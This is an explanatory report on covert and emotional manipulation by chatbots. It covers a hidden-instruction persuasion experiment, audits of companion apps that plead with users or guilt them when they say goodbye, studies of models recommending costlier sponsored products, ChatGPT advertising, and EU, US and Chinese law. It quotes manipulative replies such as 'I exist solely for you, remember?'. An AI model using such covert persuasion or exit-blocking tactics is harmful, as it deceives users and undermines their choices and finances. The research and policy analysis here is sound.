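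Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla kept most of the realism while asking for consent. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they built a working chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants knew that they were in a study, were talking to an AI and might see "persuasive information", but they did not know the subject or which version of the chatbot they had. This resembles agreeing in advance to a type of influence without being told about each instance.

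After four weeks of ordinary chatbot use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

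The covert version had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07), while the one open conversation had an effect of 0.36. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the researchers estimate that the covert version would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open one by 21 points.

Participants barely noticed the covert attempt to persuade them. They were slightly more likely than people with the ordinary chatbot to think their chatbot was biased (by about 0.12 standard deviations) or trying to persuade them (about 0.13), and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. The number of messages is weak evidence that they were content, because the researchers paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

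People noticed the open attempt far more than the covert one. The open group's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them was 1.55 standard deviations stronger than that of people who had a neutral conversation. They still moved ten times as far as the covert group, so recognising persuasion was evidently not enough to stop it.

Velez and colleagues do not report debriefing participants about the hidden instruction. Other researchers have shown that debriefing is practical even when it comes late. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment with a writing assistant that had a built-in opinion about social media. Afterward, the team sent participants an explanation and a link to a balanced overview of the subject, and 1,469 people completed this debriefing in a median time of under two minutes. Without a similar debriefing, people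 whose views shifted cannot reconsider the change knowing what caused it.

### Why covert persuasion achieved so little

The most obvious reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to the covert version never encountered it because they asked about other things. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it touches on jobs, money and technology. Immigration and abortion would have offered even fewer openings, since they came up in 0.3% and 0.04% of conversations on the platform.

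But rarity explains only part of the result. The hidden instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side at least once. If it influenced only those people, its average effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or roughly 0.07 standard deviations. That is twice the effect on the whole group, but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations suggested that they would give the chatbot more openings heard more of its arguments, but this did not make them more persuaded.

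The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Some of the covert version's effect may also have faded before the researchers measured it at the end of eight weeks, whereas they measured the open version's effect immediately.

In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers chose the subject. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction to stress social media's benefits for mental health to some people and gave others a balanced account.

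| Type of persuasion | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Covert, on basic income, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
| Covert, on basic income, people who heard the argument because of the instruction | 0.068 |
| Covert, on social media, after payment to discuss it | 0.17 |
| Open, on basic income, one conversation | 0.36 |

The social media result is not strictly comparable, because its subject and comparison group were different. But it suggests that covert persuasion works considerably better when the conversation is already about the persuader's subject. About 0.10 standard deviations of that shift remained three weeks later.

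### Choosing the topic as a form of control

Most of the controls a chatbot user might have depend on her knowing about the persuasion attempt, but she can choose the topic without knowing. A participant who asked for a recipe heard nothing about basic income, and one who asked about her budget could skip a stray sentence on the subject. This reduced the influence on her without any downside for her, so it was a meaningful control even though she did not know she was using it.

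But some of the protection came from the researchers' restraint. They told the chatbot to be brief and subtle, and had another model delete closing paragraphs where the argument looked forced. A company could be pushier, though Velez and colleagues expect users would then notice and might leave.

The company also controls the screen where people choose what to discuss. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across the subject of basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Users could still discuss whatever they liked, but within three weeks the share who had come across the subject had almost doubled. At the earlier pace, that would have taken another 11 weeks.

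The protection largely disappears when a person raises the persuader's subject herself. The Reddit users posted opinions they wanted to debate, and the AI accounts replied to those opinions. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people came to choose a book, and 61.2% chose a sponsored one. The phone customer asks which plan to take, the decision the shop wants to influence. A patient who asks a chatbot whether to try a drug would be in the same position if the drug's maker had paid for the answer.

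Such conversations may matter most even if they are a small share of the total. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, users asked its chatbot Claude for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01% of American conversations in one week of September 2026. Someone who has hundreds of conversations a year may ask for voting advice in just one, and choosing other topics in the rest won't protect her in that one.

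Velez and colleagues studied one issue on which few people have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. They also point out that even an effect this small could matter in a close election if a popular chatbot influenced millions of people. A user can't prevent that by changing the subject in her own conversations. But a chatbot can persuade people only through what it writes, so the researchers suggest that independent auditors could send it the same questions repeatedly and check whether its answers become more political.

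## Audits of deployed chatbots: leaving, advertising and settings

Researchers have already audited companion apps in a similar way, by repeatedly saying goodbye to the chatbot and recording its replies. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot, since they could just close the window. They searched three collections of real conversations for 60 parting phrases, such as "goodbye" and "gtg". People used one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% with the wellness app Flourish, and in 11.8% during an earlier experiment on loneliness. In long conversations, the share could exceed half. A goodbye matters to the app's owner because it shows that the user is about to leave while the chatbot can still send one more message.

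### Goodbyes in six companion apps

In the audit, the language model GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion chatbot and then sent a prepared goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps, and two researchers independently checked the replies for six tactics: suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, claiming that the departure was hurtful, pressing the user with questions, ignoring the goodbye, and describing the companion holding the user back.

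| App | Replies that used a tactic, out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no paid extras at the time, and the researchers included it because they expected it to let users leave. It shows that a companion app can do without these tactics, but not that the other apps use them to make money, since Chai also had advertisements and paid extras but used the tactics far less often than Talkie. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the companies asked for such replies or the models picked them up in training. On Character.ai, some may also come from the users who write the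 characters.

Although the paper's abstract describes the farewells as real, no person was trying to leave. The audit is good evidence of what the apps write to a new user after a few messages, but a companion might respond differently to someone it has talked with for months, and a short audit would miss that. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that over four weeks of conversations, GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions and increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere.

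### Staying after goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. A prominent button let participants end the conversation immediately, and they didn't know they would earn more by staying.

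In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint: "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
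| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Hurt: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer. The paper reports a rise of up to 14 times in the number of messages people sent, which was the result for the hint. The multiple is so large partly because people who got an ordinary farewell sent almost nothing afterwards. The hint kept people 82 seconds longer, and it was one of the rarer tactics, appearing in about 58 of the 1,000 goodbyes to the first five apps. If every tactic worked as well in those apps as it did with Jessie, the average goodbye would take roughly 15 seconds longer.

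The delay could be greater for people who are attached to their companion. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation, but neither is long enough to form much of a bond. On the other hand, participants said goodbye only because the researchers told them to, so they may have been easier to delay than people with a real reason to leave.

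People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In the experiment on conversation length, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. With the other tactics, anger seems to have prompted some of the extra messages, as people told the chatbot off. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of people answered politely. After the chatbot "grabbed" one participant by the arm, the participant offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST".

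This is why an exit button can be a weak control. Participants were free to press it, but the chatbot's reply made doing so feel like walking out on someone mid-conversation. Anyone who left after the hint also had to give up hearing the "one more thing". A better exit would let users end the conversation without receiving another message, or guarantee a plain farewell when they say goodbye.

The risk of losing customers might discourage companies from using the cruder tactics, since restraint and claims of hurt made people much more inclined to quit the app. But the hint, which kept people longest, made them no more inclined to quit, so a company that cared only about time spent in the app could drop the cruder tactics and keep the hint. People were stating their intentions about a fictional app, so the results can't show how many real users would leave.

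### Leaving the app altogether

Leaving a companion app for good can involve cancelling a subscription as well as ending a conversation. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) signed up to five of the most popular companion apps in November 2025, subscribed, and then cancelled. They recorded 276 dark patterns, although annotators disagreed about some of them. In four of the apps (Linky, Replika, Paradot and HiWaifu), the information on how to unsubscribe was unclear.

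The researchers also told each companion they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's answer began "Wait, please don't go!" and Linky asked "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's character mildly reproached the user but then walked away. Replika, the only app in both audits, asked why the user wanted to cancel. One reply from each app is too few to show how common such pleas are, but the replies suggest that the behaviour in the earlier audit was not just a product of its simulated users.

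Other features make it harder to leave. All five apps have their own currency, so a user who leaves may abandon a balance she has paid for. Three also award levels for the relationship, which she would lose. Closing an app may not stop it from contacting her. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for switching notifications on.

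Some researchers now treat a chatbot's response to a user leaving as a safety issue. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test for companion chatbots, includes an example in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite respects a user's wish to leave, and a judge rates the conversation as safe. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, recommends that companions let conversations end naturally and never express jealousy or distress when a user leaves.

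### Advertisements in ChatGPT

General-purpose chatbots have a different reason to influence their users if they carry advertising. In 2024 OpenAI still said it had no current interest in putting advertisements in ChatGPT conversations. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* advised readers to take that statement "with a pinch of salt". The company began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

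ChatGPT shows advertisements only to adults on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says an advertisement may appear below an answer or while ChatGPT is creating an image. OpenAI makes several promises about these advertisements, some of which are much easier for outsiders to check than others.

| OpenAI's promise | What the user can see | What an outsider can check |
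|---|---|---|
| Advertisements carry a label and stay separate from answers | The label and the layout | Almost everything, using test accounts |
| Advertisers cannot influence answers | Only the answer | Whether answers differ between accounts with and without advertisements, but not how OpenAI trained the model |
| No advertisements near personal health, mental health or politics | Any advertisement that appears | How often they appear near such topics, though OpenAI decides what counts as sensitive |
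| Past chats play no part once personalisation is off | A switch and an explanation of each advertisement | Whether test accounts with different histories get different advertisements |
| Advertisers never see conversations | Nothing | Very little without access to OpenAI's systems |

The first promise has held up so far. Emma Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers for *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026. They found the advertisements clearly separated from the answers, as Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports. Microsoft's Copilot separates the two less clearly. In tests by the company behind Adblock Plus, it wrote a sentence connected to the user's request directly above the sponsored content.

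Lurie and colleagues also found that accounts set up to represent people in poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get advertisements, a pattern no single user could have noticed. The odds fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 of median household income, so a difference of $10,000 would lower them by about 18%. The researchers couldn't determine the cause from the audit, and OpenAI may not have intended the pattern. Even so, the people least able to afford an advertisement-free plan may also see the most advertising.

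Whether advertisers influence the answers is harder to establish. SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing tools, found in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* that in 96.37% of placements the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. Adblock Plus found that answers sometimes recommended a competitor of the advertiser. Both results are consistent with OpenAI's promise, but neither rules out a slight bias in how an answer describes a product. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users can't detect such a bias without access to the training data and process. An outside researcher could ask the same question from accounts with and without ads, but this would miss a bias introduced in training, because it would affect both accounts.

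SE Ranking also found advertisements on 28.69% of healthcare prompts. This doesn't necessarily break OpenAI's promise, which covers personal health conversations. A question about a lump in the breast surely counts as one, but a question about comparing health insurers may not. Outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI breaks its promise until it publishes a testable definition of a personal health conversation.

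A March 2026 update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that advertisements had no effect on the company's measures of trust and that dismissal rates were low, but it gives no figures. Low dismissal rates do not necessarily show that users are satisfied. People may leave advertisements in place because they find them useful or because they overlook them, as many did with the "Sponsored" links in the experiment by Tang, Sun and colleagues.

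The separation between answers and advertising also has a new exception. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that users can talk to after clicking on a business's advertisement. If the phone shop bought one, the customer would move from an answer that the shop could not influence to a conversation that it had paid for. She would learn from the label who was behind the agent, but not that the shop had told it to sell the £45 plan. OpenAI promises that the business would see only the messages she sent it directly, which protects the rest of her chats but does not limit the sales pitch.

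### Turning advertising and memory off

ChatGPT users can hide an advertisement, ask why they are seeing it, delete the data OpenAI uses to choose advertisements, and switch off advertisement personalisation. Deleted data stops influencing which advertisements they see, though OpenAI may keep it for up to 30 days.

When a user switches off personalisation, ChatGPT still shows advertisements but stops using other chats, memories and past interactions with advertisements to choose them. It still uses the current conversation, and *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model works out what the user wants across several turns. Once the phone customer has described her budget and data use, that conversation may be enough to target an advertisement to her.

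Europeans get a more protective default. Advertisements arrived there in late August 2026, initially without personalisation, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026). *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that OpenAI's European privacy policy requires the user's consent for personalised advertisements, which can draw on earlier chats, but not for generic ones, which are based on the current chat, location, time of day and device. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a prompt that asks users to opt in before personalisation begins. A user who ignores the prompt still sees advertisements, but they don't draw on her past chats. In the American test, OpenAI matched advertisements to past chats from the start and offered a setting to manage this.

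People on the Free plan can remove advertisements without paying, but they get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation. A user does this by opening the settings, selecting the advertising controls, choosing to change her plan, picking "Reduce message limits" and confirming. Going back can be much quicker, because a banner may offer a "Show ads" button when she runs out of messages. OpenAI explains the trade-off, so this is a real choice, but switching is easier in the direction that earns the company money. Subscribers to Go, who already pay, don't have this option and must move down to Free or up to a more expensive plan.

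ChatGPT's Temporary Chat is the simplest way to avoid both advertising and memory, since it shows no advertisements and neither uses nor updates what ChatGPT remembers. It is a useful control for a single sensitive question, but less practical for someone who relies on ChatGPT to remember an ongoing project.

By default, ChatGPT has no access to the advertisements shown next to its answers. This supports the claim that advertisements don't affect the answers, but it makes the advertisements harder to contest in conversation, which is where people in the experiment by Tang and colleagues tended to complain. A user who wants to ask ChatGPT why she is seeing an advertisement for a mattress must first open the advertisement's menu and select "Ask ChatGPT".

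Companion apps can make memory harder to inspect. When a researcher on Rauh's team clicked to see the "memories" that Paradot had announced it was creating, the app showed an offer to upgrade. It is difficult for users to correct or delete memories they must pay to read. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends giving users clear ways to delete memories or start again without leaving the companion.

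### The developers' written rules

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, whichever company deploys them. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) gives a simplified list of rules from a 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec. The list includes "No other objectives" and a ban on helping anyone carry out targeted manipulation of political views, but also "Follow all applicable instructions". The phone shop's sales goal comes from an instruction, so a rule against the model having its own objectives would not obviously stop it.

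Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for its model Claude in January 2026. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), which criticizes the document, notes that it is more than a statement of ideals, because Anthropic trained an earlier model by rewarding answers that complied with a shorter set of principles. According to *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), OpenAI's Model Spec directly addresses conflicts of interest between a company and its users, while Anthropic's constitution acknowledges the risk of manipulation in weaker wording and mostly in connection with politics. For some other developers, the paper found no public discussion of manipulation or conflicts of interest.

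*Corporate Loyalty* also tested models' behavior for one kind of bias and found that some play down controversies about their own developers more than controversies about others. This is evidence against the neutrality many developers promise, but it doesn't show whether anyone intended the bias or how the same models would handle a secret sales goal.

Tests of sponsored recommendations are closer to the phone shop example. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier work by Wu and colleagues, in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when their instructions gently favoured it. A developer's written rules evidently don't guarantee that its model will put the traveller's budget first. The paper also tested a remedy that needs no new setting, a request of about thirty tokens (some two dozen words), which sharply reduced sponsored recommendations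 in twelve models.

The phone customer could try this without knowing about the sales goal, by asking for a table of every plan with its price and data allowance. The table would make the £12 plan hard to overlook, unless the shop had also told the chatbot to leave that plan out.

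## Legal duties to disclose and bans on manipulation

Whether the shop may tell its chatbot to leave out the £12 plan depends partly on where the customer lives. Neither the EU nor the United States has a general rule that sellers must reveal the goals they give their chatbots. Some of their laws require companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, and others ban deception or manipulation, but each covers only certain companies, techniques or harms.

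### The AI Act's bans

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these are true:

- The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- The technique is meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
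- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025, though the guidelines do not bind courts. Under these guidelines, a system can fall under the ban even if nobody designed it to manipulate, for instance because it learned manipulative techniques in training. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. They also allow lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's ability to choose. The Act's explanatory preamble likewise says that ordinary advertising is not in itself harmful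 manipulation if it complies with the law.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires no deception, so it could cover a chatbot that openly pressed expensive loans on people who desperately needed money. But it too requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

### What chatbots and political advertisers must disclose

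Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required a chatbot's provider, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the conversation. (The Council announced its final approval of amendments to the Act on 29 June, according to WKO's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026*, but the duty still took effect.) The provider need not tell people they are dealing with an AI if that is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Nearly everyone in the British disclosure experiment recognised the AI without a label, so some companies may argue that they need not give notice.

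Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require a chatbot to reveal who is paying for the conversation or what they want from it. A company that uses AI to recognise emotions must tell the people affected, but the Act's definition covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's voice, so a company whose companion app infers from a user's messages that she is lonely has no such duty. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that customer-service chatbots generally face minimal obligations under the Act.

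Political advertisers have to disclose more, and their duties are close to intent disclosure. Under Regulation 2024/900, which has applied since 10 October 2025, a political advertisement must carry a label that names its sponsor, identifies the election or law it concerns, and states whether the advertiser targeted it at particular people. Anyone who uses personal data to target political advertisements online needs explicit consent from the people whose data they use, and must explain the main targeting criteria and whether AI helped to select the audience.

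However, the regulation deals with published messages and has no rules for conversations. Its definition covers messages spread "by any means", so a party that pays for a campaign chatbot might fall under it. It is unclear how the label would work when the chatbot writes a new argument for every voter. A general-purpose chatbot that leans towards one party but has no sponsor probably falls outside the regulation.

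### Unfair commercial practices and deceptive interfaces

For a shop, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 matters more than the AI Act. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, describes it as a general safety net that covers any trader targeting EU consumers, before, during and after a sale. Under the directive, an authority considers whether a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, and does not have to prove significant harm.

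A practice can be unfair because it misleads consumers, omits information they need, or is aggressive. Aggressive practices include harassment and "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to pressure someone. The directive also bans a list of practices in all circumstances, such as falsely stating that an offer is about to end.

The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. If a trader could foresee that a practice would mainly affect an identifiable group especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", the authority must judge the practice from the perspective of an average member of that group.

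Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but only on online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks. The ban also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the General Data Protection Regulation already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

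The Commission published its proposal on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions. The proposal would turn the directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, starting 12 months after it enters into force. The Commission could then investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

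Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every trader with an interface, including the phone shop. *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a piece on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, summarises Article 10's list of ten banned designs from press reports on a leaked draft. The list included repeatedly stressing scarcity at the checkout, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and repeatedly asking people to reverse a decision. A chatbot that kept returning to the £45 plan after the customer had chosen the £12 one would be doing the last of these. But a court would have to decide whether a rule on designing and operating an interface covers the sentences a chatbot writes. The reported list also does not mention leaving out the cheapest suitable product.

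Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and certain AI interactions. In the leaked draft, these included AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to keep people talking. The main duty would be to let users switch such features off. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) objects that this leaves people to protect themselves. The Commission considered turning the features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Of the consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred features that people must switch on.

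The consent-banner experiments support this criticism, since people mostly kept whatever setting they were given. Companion apps raise a further difficulty, because people usually use them for the simulated relationship. Few users would switch off the relationship to stop a companion from pleading when they say goodbye. They would need a separate switch for the pleading, or a ban on it.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 3(3) of the proposal would confirm that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". An authority might therefore be able to treat an AI system's manipulative pleading when a user says goodbye as an unfair practice, even if the user bought nothing.

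*EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a draft seen by the news agency AFP also gave consumers access to a human customer-service operator on request. The phone customer could then ask someone else, although that person would also work for the shop.

*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms. The law firm Freshfields adds that bans on specific designs could miss new practices and discourage experiments with better ones. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that consumer law often prohibits dark patterns already, but says they spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness case by case. A list of banned designs would make unfairness easier to prove for buttons and checkout pages, but would help less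 with conversation.

### American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 50. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce, whatever technology the seller uses.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses can amount to a substantial injury if many people suffer them. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces these standards, ordered seven companies to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from them. Such an inquiry does not establish that anyone broke the law.

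Since July 2019, California law has banned using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation, if the aim is to sell something or influence a vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law, no matter how the bot persuades people.

Newer state laws cover companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues, that the user is not talking to a human. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. California's, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person might think the companion was human, and a break reminder every three hours if the operator knows the user is a minor. Both laws also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal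 thoughts. Both exempt chatbots used only for customer service, and neither requires a companion to disclose that its operator wants longer conversations or more subscriptions.

### China's rules on human-like AI

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures that went further on manipulation and exit. They covered AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. Providers would have to make clear to users that they were talking to an AI, and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. The draft would also ban services designed to replace users' social lives or make them addicted, and the use of "emotional traps" to get users to make unreasonable decisions.

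The draft's rule on leaving addressed the behaviour that the audits of companion apps found. An emotional companion had to offer an easy way out and stop when the user asked to leave, whether by pressing a button or typing a goodbye. A reply such as "I want to say one more thing" would seem to break that rule, and an inspector could check for it without deciding whether the reply was manipulative. The draft would probably not have covered the phone shop's chatbot, because it has no emotional relationship with its customers.

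### The phone shop under EU law

Suppose the shop sells the same plans in Germany and California, at equivalent prices. (Britain has its own consumer statute, with tests similar to the directive's.) A banner identifies the chatbot as an AI. The customer says she uses four gigabytes a month and asks which plan to take. The chatbot recommends the £45 plan without mentioning the £12 one, and everything it writes is true.

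In Germany, the banner satisfies Article 50 of the AI Act. An authority could argue under Article 5(1)(a) that the technique was deceptive, because the shop told the chatbot to conceal its goal, and that the customer made a decision she would not otherwise have made. The case would probably fail because the article requires significant harm. For most customers, a loss of £792 over two years is hard to call significant in a law that bans such systems outright. It might be significant for someone very poor, and if the chatbot had exploited her poverty, Article 5(1)(b) could apply too. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act doesn't apply, because a shop's own website is not an online platform.

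The directive gives her a better chance. She asked for a recommendation based on her usage, so an authority could find that the chatbot withheld information she needed to make an informed decision. The shop would reply that no retailer has to recommend its cheapest product, and that the average consumer would have looked at the price list. The outcome is uncertain and may depend on how easily she could have found the other plans.

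The directive also treats hiding the commercial intent of a practice as a misleading omission, unless that intent is apparent from the context. Most people know that a shop wants to sell them something, so the shop could probably keep its instruction about the £45 plan secret. Its case would be weaker if it had called the chatbot an "independent adviser".

### The phone shop under American law

In California, the banner protects the shop from liability under the bot law, and the companion law exempts the shop's chatbot because it is used only for customer service. Section 5 of the FTC Act and California's general consumer law still apply.

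Under Section 5, the FTC could argue that the recommendation was a half-truth, since it implied that the £45 plan suited her usage. The FTC does not usually treat pure silence as deception, so the wording of the recommendation would matter a great deal. The FTC could also call the practice unfair. If 10,000 customers each overpaid by £792, they would lose £7.92 million in total, which is surely a substantial injury. But the shop would argue that each customer could have avoided the loss by checking the prices on the next page.

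Small changes to the chatbot would make some of these cases much easier and others harder.

| What the chatbot does | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Poses as a human called Sophie | Breaches Article 50, and probably the directive | Probably deceptive; may also breach California's bot law |
| Falsely writes that no cheaper plan would cover four gigabytes | Misleading under the directive | Deceptive |
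| Falsely writes that the offer ends in ten minutes | On the directive's list of banned practices | Deceptive |
| Writes only true sentences and never mentions the £12 plan | Uncertain under the directive | Uncertain |
| Declares its sales goal, then plays on her fear of running out of data | Probably lawful, unless the pressure amounts to undue influence | Probably lawful |

The law is clearest about false statements, but a chatbot can persuade people without making any. The law barely covers a chatbot that declares its goal and then uses fear to persuade, although this would count as manipulation under two of the three philosophical accounts.

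### The harm threshold

Critics of the AI Act's ban argue that it requires too much harm before it applies. A chatbot that costs each of a million people a small sum might do more total damage than one that ruins ten people, but it is harder to show that the first chatbot caused any one person significant harm. The guidelines do take into account the number of people affected, but this only partly solves the problem.

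Reserving a ban with such large fines for the worst cases makes sense for commerce, including the phone shop, because consumer law covers the rest without a harm threshold. But the directive does not apply to politics. If a chatbot covertly changes how someone votes, she has not lost money or suffered a physical or psychological injury. The AI Act classifies systems intended to influence people's votes as high-risk, which requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties fall mainly on companies, though, and do not require a chatbot to tell the voter which side it has been instructed to favour.

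### The word "subliminal"

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act banned only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and only if they caused physical or psychological harm. In cognitive science, a subliminal stimulus is one that can affect people's behaviour without their noticing it. The Commission's example was an inaudible sound that makes a lorry driver drive for longer than is safe.

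Bermúdez and colleagues argued that banning only subliminal techniques would achieve little. The effects of subliminal stimuli are weak and rarely last longer than a tenth of a second, and a sound that one person can't hear may be audible to another. The techniques that worry people most, such as targeting someone's personality, use messages that the person can see. *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2023) makes a similar point using the philosopher Radim Bělohrad's distinction between hiding a message's content and hiding the intent behind it. A ban on subliminal techniques deals only with hidden content.

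The final Act addresses much of this criticism. It extends the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques, counts financial harm, and covers people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. Its preamble also mentions techniques that people are aware of but cannot resist, so disclosing a technique is not automatically a defence.

But the wider ban is also vaguer. The Act does not define manipulation, and philosophers disagree about whether influence has to be hidden to qualify. A company reading Article 5 can be fairly sure that it forbids inaudible sounds, but much less sure whether it forbids a frightening statement that is true.

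### The average consumer in a tailored conversation

The directive's average-consumer test made sense when thousands of people saw the same advertisement. A chatbot can look for whatever works on one person, and a trick that wouldn't sway the average consumer may be very effective on her. Cohen similarly criticises the draft AI Act for treating some groups as vulnerable and everyone else as not. Domínguez de Olazábal adds that vulnerability depends on the situation, since tiredness, loneliness or money trouble can change how anyone responds to pressure.

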